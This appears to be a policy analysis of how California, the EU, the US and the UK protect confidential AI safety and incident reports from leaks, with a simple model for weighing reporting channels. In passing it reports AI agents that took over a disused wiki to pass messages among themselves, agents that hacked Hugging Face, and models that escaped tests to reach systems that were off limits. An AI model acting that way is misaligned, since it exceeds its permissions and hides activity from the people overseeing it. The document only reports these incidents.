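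Cal OES may therefore have received few incident reports. Its first annual report on them is due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires Cal OES to anonymise and aggregate the incidents, which may be hard when only a few companies train such models.

### How California law protects the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. The Legislature justified this by finding that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

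The exemption does not require officials to keep reports confidential, and SB 53 sets no penalty for an official who discloses one. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. The legal deterrent is therefore much weaker than the prison terms for disclosing tax returns.

The exemption covers incident reports only if they are "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", but a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life may send its warning to a city police department instead. The police would then have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for investigation records, to withhold the warning.

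SB 53 requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and to guard them against unauthorised access. This is sensible, because overly wide access made many of the earlier losses worse. The law sets no such duty for incident reports unrelated to internal use, or for employee reports held by the Attorney General.

The law also sets no retention period for the state's copies and doesn't require Cal OES to tell a developer if its report leaks. FISMA, the federal security law, does not cover state agencies. California's own breach notification law does, but it protects personal information, so it would not apply to the theft of a risk summary that named nobody.

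### When California passes a report on

Under SB 53, the Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They don't need a judge's approval or the developer's consent, and the law doesn't require them to tell whoever submitted the report.

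The provision granting this power does not mention the internal-use summaries. That omission and the need-to-know rule suggest that lawmakers meant Cal OES to keep the summaries to itself, but the law does not expressly ban sharing them.

The list of risks to consider does not include revealing the identity of an employee who made a report. This looks like an oversight, since the same law forbids the Attorney General to compromise employees' confidentiality in the annual report on their disclosures. An older statute gives some protection to people who call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline by requiring officials to keep their identities confidential during the initial review.

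Employees need that protection because SB 53's own rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At some companies this group may be small, and a manager who saw the report could probably guess who wrote it. SB 53 helps the employee mainly after they have been identified. It bans retaliation, and once an employee shows that the report contributed to their treatment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

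The records exemption applies only under California's Public Records Act. The Legislature answers records requests under a separate law, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Federal agencies answer them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which recognises secrecy required by other federal statutes but not by state ones. To keep a report held by a federal agency confidential, a developer would therefore have to rely mainly on FOIA exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information.

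The developer would have a reasonable case for keeping the report confidential, because it keeps such material private and sent the report through a channel that California describes as confidential. But someone seeking the report could argue that California's promise does not bind a federal agency, or that an account of a safety failure, like some companies' compliance reports, is not "commercial". An employee's report would fall under different exemptions, for personal privacy and for confidential law enforcement sources, and its protection might depend on whether a judge inferred a promise of confidentiality.

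California could reduce these risks by getting a written promise of confidentiality from the federal agency before sending anything. The promise would help more against records requests than against further sharing within the federal government, as the transfer of taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities showed.

Some reports may never reach California. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply by following that rule, even if it doesn't require a report to the state. A developer that chose this option might send its only report to a federal agency, where California's exemption would not apply.

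### The Cal OES portal

Developers and the public submit reports through an online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES describes the portal as secure and submissions as confidential, but does not explain on that page who hosts the portal, who can read the reports or how long it keeps them. The host matters because Opexus, which ran a complaints portal for a federal agency, employed two convicted hackers.

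The centre whose page carries the link is the hub of the state's cybersecurity work. According to the statute that governs it, published by Counsel Stack, its members include the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard, the University of California and a utilities association, and its job includes sharing cyber threat information among them. The statute does not give these members access to AI safety reports, and Cal OES may well keep the portal separate. But people who send secrets to Cal OES could reasonably want to know who has access, and it could easily reassure them by publishing a list.

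The same statute protects some other information more strictly. By 1 January 2027 the centre must produce a "playbook" for sharing information about threats that involve AI. Information about cyber threats or defences that someone shares under the playbook will be confidential "notwithstanding any other law", and the state may pass it only to approved state employees and contractors. A company that reports a security flaw this way will have stronger legal protection than a developer whose SB 53 incident report describes the same flaw.

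Public evidence on the security of California's agencies is general and rather old. In January 2022 the California State Auditor found that the Department of Technology, which oversees information security across the state government, had not determined how secure the agencies were overall. This finding is about the department's oversight and provides little evidence about Cal OES's own systems.

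The most detailed outside work on SB 53 focuses on getting information to the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) argues that early choices, such as how to triage incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Ziosi also urges the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

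Its list of contributors and advisers shows how small this field is. One of them has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Cal OES needs specialists who can understand a risk summary, but developers want to hire the same people, so an official who reads one company's summaries this year may work for its competitor next year. SB 53 contains no rule about such moves.

### California's plans to collect more

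California is likely to ask for more. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new AI safety plans amid alarm over rogue AI incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

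If lawmakers adopt these proposals, Cal OES will probably hold more reports about more serious weaknesses. The independent testers would also hold confidential information, because they would need detailed access to judge a model properly. Each tester would add another set of staff and computers to protect. Newsom has already told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one creating a framework for organisations that verify AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

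OpenAI has also proposed that SB 53 cover conduct by a model that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A report of such an incident might describe a weakness in the victim's defences. If the report leaked before the victim had fixed the weakness, it could harm an organisation that had submitted nothing and might not know the report existed.

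### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring both states' frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Her office also announced an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of holding companies' confidential files because it supervises banks and insurers.

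A developer with a serious incident may have to report it to several states, each with its own staff, computers and records law. California's exemption does not bind New York or Illinois, so the contents are only as well protected as they are in the least protective state.

### What the AI Office receives

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice spells out what to send, and developers that do not follow it must show that they comply in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that signs the code must give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report covers:

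- how the developer built the model, and the instructions that govern its behaviour;
- the tests for each serious risk, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- every safeguard and its limitations;
- the security measures that protect the model from theft;
- a high-level description of development plans for the next six months.

A competitor would value the plans, and someone trying to steal the model could learn from the report how the company protects it. Some of the samples might themselves be dangerous, for example if they came from a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The report is much more like the vaccine dossiers that intruders stole from the European Medicines Agency than like California's short summaries.

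The AI Office's collection also grows quickly. Developers must update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, unless little has changed, and send the Office each update within five business days of confirming it. On request, they must provide a detailed description of the model's architecture.

Incident reports contain more information than their Californian equivalents. The developer must eventually explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the incident and the safeguards that failed. An attacker could use such a report to repeat the incident if the developer had not yet fixed the problem. Reporting deadlines range from two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A copy also goes to national authorities where the rules require it.

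The Commission has confirmed receiving at least one incident report from OpenAI. The report concerned the company's agents, which had taken over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson acknowledged the filing but would not give its date. The Commission thus kept the report's contents private but revealed its sender and subject. This did OpenAI little harm because it had already admitted the incident, but a similar confirmation could hurt a company whose incident was still secret.

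### The EU's duty to secure and delete

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and any other person or company involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It should therefore cover contractors, whom the American Trade Secrets Act generally does not.

Article 78 also limits how much data authorities hold and requires them to secure it, which SB 53 mostly does not. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. While they hold it, they must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* repeats the confidentiality and security duties for documentation that developers provide about their models.

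These are the strongest written protections any of the recipients has. A working deletion rule would have greatly reduced the losses at OPM and the OCC. But the article lets officials decide when they no longer need a file, and the AI Office has a reason to keep old reports. Under the code, a developer can get lighter treatment for a new model by showing it is at least as safe as an earlier one. One of the conditions is that the AI Office has received a report on the earlier model. Officials can argue that they need the old report as long as developers can still make such comparisons.

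The necessity rule is similarly weak because it limits what authorities may request, while the code has developers routinely send the full model report. The AI Office could reduce the risk of leaks by reading the most sensitive parts on the developer's own systems, as American bank regulators now plan to do with some of the banks' files.

The Act leaves authorities considerable room to share confidential information, and Article 78 does not require the developer's consent. The article doesn't restrict authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements offering adequate protection.

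Members of the public can ask for Commission documents under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission may refuse a request in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A request therefore seems unlikely to force the release of a full model report, but it might yield parts of one.

### The theft from the Commission's cloud account

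On 19 March 2026 an intruder obtained a key to one of the Commission's accounts on Amazon's cloud service. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the key had leaked through a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The Commission had received that version through its normal software updates.

The intruder looked for more credentials, created a new access key to avoid detection and copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The Commission's security staff received alerts about unusual activity on 24 March and secured the account the next day. ShinyHunters, which broke into the NAIC a few months later, published the data on 28 March.

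The account supported public websites on the EU's europa.eu platform. The stolen data related to as many as 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 of them within the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. CERT-EU did not name the clients or mention the AI Office, so it is unknown whether the thieves took any AI Office material.

Model reports were probably not among the stolen files, because the account served public websites and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. Messages that people sent to EU bodies through websites are more likely to have been exposed. The stolen data included nearly 52,000 files connected with outgoing email. Most were automated notices with little content, but some replies may have included the original message.

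The Commission detected this intrusion in five days, while the OCC took 21 months to detect its own. It also told CERT-EU within about a day of the first alerts, as the EU's 2023 cybersecurity rules require. But in those five days the intruder took 340 gigabytes of data, measured uncompressed. The stolen key could also have given access to other Commission accounts, though CERT-EU found no sign that the intruder used it that way.

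### Anonymous reports to the AI Office

Employees and others with a professional connection to an AI developer can report violations through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can stay anonymous, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. NASA's aviation safety analysts, by contrast, can no longer contact a reporter after returning the ID strip.

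Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists a web address for the tool that belongs to a domain called Integrity Line, not to an EU one, which suggests that an outside supplier runs the software. A specialist may protect anonymity better than a general government website, and keeping the tool off the europa.eu platform reduces the number of systems that a single break-in can reach. But the AI Office then depends on the supplier's security and choice of staff.

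No software can guarantee anonymity, either. An attached document may identify its sender if only a few people at the company had access to it. An employee can reduce this risk by describing the document instead of uploading it, but the AI Office would then have weaker evidence.

### The American and British testing bodies

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of about $10 million a year and no permanent head. It reports informally to the White House. CAISSI can presumably use the Commerce Department's security staff and systems, but these did not stop hackers linked to China from reading then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email in 2023.

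CAISI's work includes testing models before public release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. Developers may not yet have fixed the weaknesses these early tests find, so the results could be more useful to an attacker than a report on a finished model.

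FOIA exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act apply to this material. Exemption 4 fits almost ideally when a company submits information voluntarily, keeps it private, and sends it under a promise of confidentiality.

It is much less clear who else in the government may see the material. The administration has not published the testing framework, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Informal reporting to the White House makes it harder to trace whom the material is later shared with, because a conversation may leave no written request that a court or an inspector could examine.

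The government could publish the framework's rules on who may read a submission, how long the government keeps it and which agencies may receive a copy without revealing anything about a model. The arguments for keeping other parts of the framework secret do not apply to these rules. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government does not look for. Developers may know the terms they have agreed to, but while the rules are secret, employees who are thinking of reporting a problem cannot judge how well the government would protect them.

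Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests models that developers share voluntarily. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold information it received in confidence. It also lets officials withhold commercially sensitive information, unless the public interest favours releasing it. The institute publishes research about AI models, so it has to decide which findings are safe to release. Developers could share less if they came to distrust the institute's security.

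### No confirmed leak so far

As of early December 2026, no public body is known to have leaked an AI safety report. The nearest known case is the theft from the Commission's cloud account, but nobody has shown that it involved an AI safety report.

This is only weak evidence that the reports are safe. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Cal OES and the AI Office have therefore been receiving reports for less time than an intruder spent unnoticed in the OCC's mailboxes, and a thief might well keep a theft quiet. CAISI and its predecessor have handled sensitive material for longer, but outsiders know less about how they protect it.

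## Whether reporting to an agency lowers the risk of a leak or moves it

A developer that sends a safety report to an agency keeps its own copy, along with the test results, emails and design documents behind it. The law sometimes requires this. A developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it in California must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

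Reporting therefore adds to the risk of a leak rather than moving it, even if the agency is much better defended than the developer, just as giving a spare house key to a careful neighbour still adds some risk.

A report to an agency can still lower the total risk if it replaces a worse disclosure. The most likely case is an employee who believes the company is hiding a danger, sees no safe way to tell anyone in authority, and walks out with complete documents. If that employee sends a regulator a two-page report instead, the agency receives only those two pages and the complete documents stay at the company. Whether official channels help keep secrets depends on how often reports replace worse disclosures, how much material the agency collects, and how long it keeps that material.

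### A test for reporting channels

Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the agency leaks the report while it holds it.
- *f* is the harm that a leak of the report would do, as a share of the harm from a leak of the complete documents.
- *d* is the fall in the chance that an employee removes complete documents, once the channel exists.
- *r* is the chance that such a removal ends in a leak.

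Count the harm from a leak of the complete documents as 1. The agency's copy adds an expected harm of *p* × *f*, and the channel removes an expected harm of *d* × *r*. The channel therefore lowers the risk of a leak when

*d* × *r* > *p* × *f*

Since *d* is a fall in the chance of a removal, it can't be larger than that chance without the channel. If there is a 3 per cent chance that someone at the company would carry the documents out, and the channel would stop two-thirds of these removals, *d* is 2 per cent. If a company's staff would never take anything, *d* is zero and any report adds risk. The value of *r* is below 100 per cent because some people who take documents show them only to a lawyer, or lose their nerve.

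### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency has a 4 per cent chance each year of leaking a particular report, and keeps it for five years. The chance of no leak in those five years is 0.96⁵, or about 81.5 per cent, so *p* is about 18.5 per cent. If the report is a short summary with an *f* of 5 per cent, *p* × *f* is about 0.92 per cent.

Suppose also that the channel lowers the chance of a removal by two percentage points, and that 30 per cent of removals end in a leak. Then *d* × *r* is 0.6 per cent, and the channel raises the overall risk of a leak.

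If the agency deletes the report after one year, *p* falls to 4 per cent and *p* × *f* to 0.2 per cent. The channel now lowers the risk, even though the agency's defences have not improved. With these numbers, the agency can keep the summary for a little over three years before the channel starts to raise the risk.

The table gives *p* × *f* for other combinations, still at 4 per cent a year. The channel lowers the risk only where *p* × *f* is below 0.6 per cent.

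| How long the agency keeps the report | Short summary (*f* = 5%) | Fuller report (*f* = 20%) | Complete documents (*f* = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.20% | 0.80% | 4.0% |
| Three years | 0.58% | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Five years | 0.92% | 3.7% | 18.5% |

An agency that collects complete documents and keeps them for five years adds about 30 times as much risk as the channel removes. To break even, the channel would have to lower the chance of a removal by more than 60 percentage points, which is possible only at a company where an employee would otherwise be more likely than not to take the files. Deleting the documents after one year greatly reduces the added risk, but it is still almost seven times the risk the channel removes.

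These results rest on invented numbers. The 4 per cent leak rate is the weakest of them, because no agency publishes the number of submissions it holds, so nobody can calculate the real rate. The conclusion about short summaries depends on that rate. At 1 per cent a year, even a summary kept for five years would pass, with a *p* × *f* of about 0.25 per cent. The conclusion about complete documents is much firmer, because with the same *d* and *r*, even an agency that deleted them after a year would need a leak rate below 0.6 per cent to break even.

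The effect on risk also depends on who sends the report. A company's own quarterly summary probably does little to stop its employees from taking documents, so *d* is close to zero and the summary almost certainly adds some risk. Only what the government learns from it can justify collecting it. A channel for employees can have a positive *d*, but employees may also send it complete documents, because people who accuse their employer want to prove their claims. The channel could also make *d* negative by prompting someone to copy files they would otherwise have left alone. An agency can limit both problems by asking for a description first and requesting particular documents only if it decides to investigate.

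### What the test leaves out

The example assumes that only one agency holds the report. If that agency sends a copy to another that is just as likely to leak and also keeps it for five years, the chance that at least one of them leaks rises to about 33.5 per cent, and *p* × *f* to about 1.7 per cent. Early deletion also helps less once another agency has a copy. If the first agency deletes the report after a year but the second keeps it for five, *p* × *f* is about 1.1 per cent, which is still higher than if one agency had kept the only copy for five years. A deletion rule that binds only the original recipient may therefore not offset the risk added by sharing.

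Some information becomes less dangerous over time, which also strengthens the case for reporting. A description of a flaw, for example, is much less useful to an attacker once the developer has repaired it. If the summary's *f* starts at 5 per cent and halves each year, the agency's copy adds only about 0.37 per cent over five years. The reporting channel then lowers the risk even without early deletion, provided that an employee's leak would have happened while the documents were new. But other information, such as test results that would help someone make a biological weapon, may be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

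Leaks at an agency and at the developers it oversees can also have a common cause. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (eSecurity Planet, August 2026) relayed a CNBC report that three incidents at the three companies all involved Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests how well AI models can hack. In each incident, a model got out of a test and reached systems that should have been off limits. No safety report leaked, but the incidents show how much rival developers can depend on one supplier. If an agency used the same supplier, a single break-in could expose its reports together with the developers' files. This overlap makes the agency's copy matter less for any one developer, since the thief already has the originals, but it makes a very large loss more likely for the public.

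A thief could also use a leaked report to steal the model itself, in which case the harm would be much greater than a small *f* implies.

The test also adds together harms that fall on different people. A company benefits when fewer of its documents leave the company, while an employee who used the channel is harmed if the agency leaks their name. An employee could therefore sensibly avoid a channel that easily passes the test from the company's point of view.

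The test's largest omission is the safety benefit of reporting, which is the reason governments collect safety reports. The test compares only the risks of leaks. In the example with five years' retention, the channel adds a net risk equal to 0.32 per cent of the harm from losing the complete documents. If that loss would cost $100 million, another invented figure, the net added risk is worth about $320,000. That is small compared with the benefit if the reports help to prevent even one serious accident, but it is hard to justify if officials never read them.

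### What has leaked from AI developers

The test leaves out the developer's own security because the developer's copy exists with or without the reporting channel. But that security still affects how easily an employee can carry documents out, and an agency's copy adds less risk if the originals were likely to leak anyway.

The earliest of the known cases is a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* says the *New York Times* revealed it. OpenAI had told its staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed its board, but not the public, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI data breach*. The company believed that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Even if both beliefs were correct, what the hacker did take could still have been valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed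 technical programmes at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

In 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Both had worked on safety there. The Decoder reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

That June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. Gladstone concluded that some leading developers had "pitiful" protection against espionage. That judgement is two and a half years old, and the companies have changed a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to how secure they are now.

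In 2025 OpenAI laid off members of the team that guarded its proprietary information, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the layoffs and said it was adapting to a wider set of threats as it grew. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company's protection ended up stronger or weaker.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, to only a small group of large companies because it feared that hackers would exploit it. A few unauthorised users gained access anyway, according to Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, a short article for investors. Anthropic had strong reasons to enforce the restriction, and the restriction apparently failed within weeks, although using a model is different from reading a company's files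 about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their staff did not notice at first when models broke out of their tests in summer 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company that misses its own model leaving a test environment might also miss a person copying files. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, blamed haste and told the newspaper that the companies "are not taking the time to do things well". Toner is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, because she supported the attempt to remove Sam Altman as its chief executive in 2023. Altman says OpenAI makes "significant efforts" to build safety into its systems at all levels.

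OpenAI appears in most of these cases, but it is also one of the most closely watched developers and has disclosed some of its failures itself, so the cases do not show that it leaks the most. In July KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped, and that the others' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Within weeks, Meta's incident also became public.

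California's reporting law, SB 53, will not fill the gap either. It treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a company's best model, the company might not have to file an incident report with the state. The law does require the largest developers to publish an account of how they protect unreleased weights. That is useful, but a company can secure its weights while still giving hundreds of people access to its risk assessments.

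Agencies have to count their security incidents, however roughly. There is no similar count for developers, so nobody can show whether agencies are better or worse defended than the companies reporting to them. The worst known losses at agencies were far larger than any on the developers' list, but agencies hold records on millions of people and their losses go back further.

### Would employees report instead of taking documents?

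The value of *d* depends on what employees would do if they had no official channel. The nearest real case is a dispute at OpenAI, but one event is not enough to calculate a rate.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had recently written publicly about the dangers of AI. Part of OpenAI's complaint concerned their work with an outside organisation that evaluates models.

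NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) identified that organisation as METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

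Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its rules during it. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had consulted his managers throughout.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox because she helped with recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If this is right, OpenAI, like several of the agencies that lost data, had left people with more access than their work required.

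OpenAI denies that it was punishing critics. It told NPR that the three had broken clear policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the evaluator. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to tell authorised sharing from a leak when the rules are unclear. It does not measure *d*, because none of the three is known to have gone to a regulator, and METR was at OpenAI by invitation. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the company replied that it agreed with their recommendations. A government channel could separate authorised sharing from leaks more clearly, because the law rather than the employer would decide what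 an employee may report. This is a good reason to expect *d* to be above zero.

But the firings could also lower *d*. The three write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Frightened employees may report less overall, or they may decide an anonymous message to a journalist is safer than an official form with their name on it.

Someone at OpenAI may already have made that choice. Before the firings, The Information published an article about supposed new model designs that would make AI systems harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limit such designs. California's channel for employees had been open since January and did not prevent this leak, though it may have prevented others.

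The law might not have protected a report on that subject anyway. Under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the SB 53 rules. An employee who merely thinks a planned design is a bad idea may not qualify. If not, the law gives them little added reason to go to the state rather than the press.

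SB 53 also covers few people. Legislators removed contractors from its protections late in the process, so outside testers and auditors have none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The safety staff who are covered gained real protection against retaliation, so the headline of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is too strong in their case. For everyone else at a developer, SB 53 gives little reason to expect a change in behaviour.

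The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, argued that the state's existing whistleblower laws already covered AI safety. If so, SB 53 changed little and its *d* is small. But Governor Newsom's expert group on AI policy had pointed out that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, and that a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. If California's existing laws have that gap, the new channel could have a larger *d*, though only among the few people who are allowed to use it.

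SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously and get monthly updates. An internal channel may persuade some people not to take documents, and it creates no copy outside the company, so *p* × *f* is zero. But employees have to trust the company they suspect in order to use it, and those who trust it least are probably the most likely to take documents.

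### The argument over wider reporting

Industry groups have objected to AI reporting rules partly on security grounds. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to cover about 15 companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked the bureau to collect only essential information, explain how it would protect that information, and state that the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. It also asked for a safer way to submit them than email, which the bureau had proposed.

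That last request looks wise after the intrusion at the OCC, the bank regulator, where staff mailboxes had accumulated banks' confidential information. The bureau planned to collect unusually valuable information from a handful of companies through the kind of system that was breached there.

The three industry groups took the argument further in a 2025 joint letter on SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. They warned that Cal OES would have to protect developers' risk summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. They wrote that the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe" without "ironclad safeguards".

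As the groups say, the summaries give thieves another place to steal the information from. But reporting would make the public less safe only if leaks did more harm than the reports prevented. No safeguard is perfect, so a rule that required perfect security would also bar developers from keeping the information.

The letter also claims that Newsom's expert group warned against "this level of disclosure". The quoted passage does not fit the case very well, because the experts were discussing what to make public. They advised giving details of specific vulnerabilities first to people who could fix them. A confidential summary for one state office is much closer to that advice than to publication.

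The bill's history weakens the objection further. An earlier version would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Legislators replaced this with a requirement to send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The summaries add a risk of a leak that would not exist if developers disclosed nothing, but competitors and attackers can learn far less than they could have if the assessments were published. Whether a reporting rule raises or lowers risk therefore depends on what would happen without it.

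Not all developers share the trade groups' view. Anthropic supported SB 53, including the confidential summaries, and argued that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed.

Advocates of wider reporting reply that governments need the information. In its comment on the 2024 proposal, Palisade Research argued that AI was improving quickly and that the federal government needed developers' information to prepare for threats to national security and public safety. Ziosi says legislators face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports from developers supply some of the evidence legislators lack.

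This is a strong argument for collecting information, but not necessarily detailed information. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked in its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A regulator needs the results to judge the model's safeguards, but an attacker may be able to use them to defeat those safeguards. Under the test, the proposal would raise *f*, and quarterly reports would keep the agency's information fresh.

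A newer proposal, made in October 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, has the same problem. It would have developers tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The government has good reason to want this information, since AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to respond to new dangers. But research methods are among the secrets a rival developer would most want.

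Some advocates also want channels for individuals, and the security case for these is stronger. The Future of Life Institute asked for a confidential way for workers at AI companies to report to the federal government. The policy research institute IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended a voluntary route for company staff and third parties. Including third parties would cover the outside testers whom SB 53 leaves out. These testers see sensitive results and can take them elsewhere, so a channel for them could have a *d* that a company's own quarterly report lacks.

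The two sides disagree less about security than it appears from their letters. An advocate of reporting could accept collecting only essential information, which lowers *f*, and storing it better, which lowers *p*. An advocate could accept CCIA's further suggestion that a developer with nothing new to report should confirm that its earlier report still holds. The agency would then hold one fewer detailed copy, with almost no loss of safety.

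The conflict is over the detail and timing of reports. CCIA wanted to report once or twice a year and have 60 days to answer follow-up questions, instead of the 30 the bureau proposed. Fewer reports mean fewer copies that could leak, but a model can go from first tests to wide use in less than six months, so a warning might arrive after release, when it is much less useful.

Less detailed reports also have a drawback, though it is often smaller than it looks. To decide whether to act, an official usually needs to know what kind of danger a test revealed, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it. The official seldom needs the exact inputs that defeated a safeguard, which cause most of the harm if they leak. When officials need those inputs, they could read them on the developer's systems and keep only their conclusions, though this takes more staff time than opening an attachment.

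Shorter retention is harder to combine with enforcement. A regulator that deletes a company's summary after a year cannot check it against what the company admits in the third year. The regulator could keep a brief record of what the company claimed, delete the technical detail, and require the company to preserve the original. California already requires developers to preserve the unredacted versions of documents they publish. A similar rule for confidential reports would let the state hold less information for a shorter time without losing the evidence, as long as the company did not destroy or alter it. The state could detect alterations by keeping a digital fingerprint of each original. This short code, calculated from the file, would be almost useless to a thief but would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
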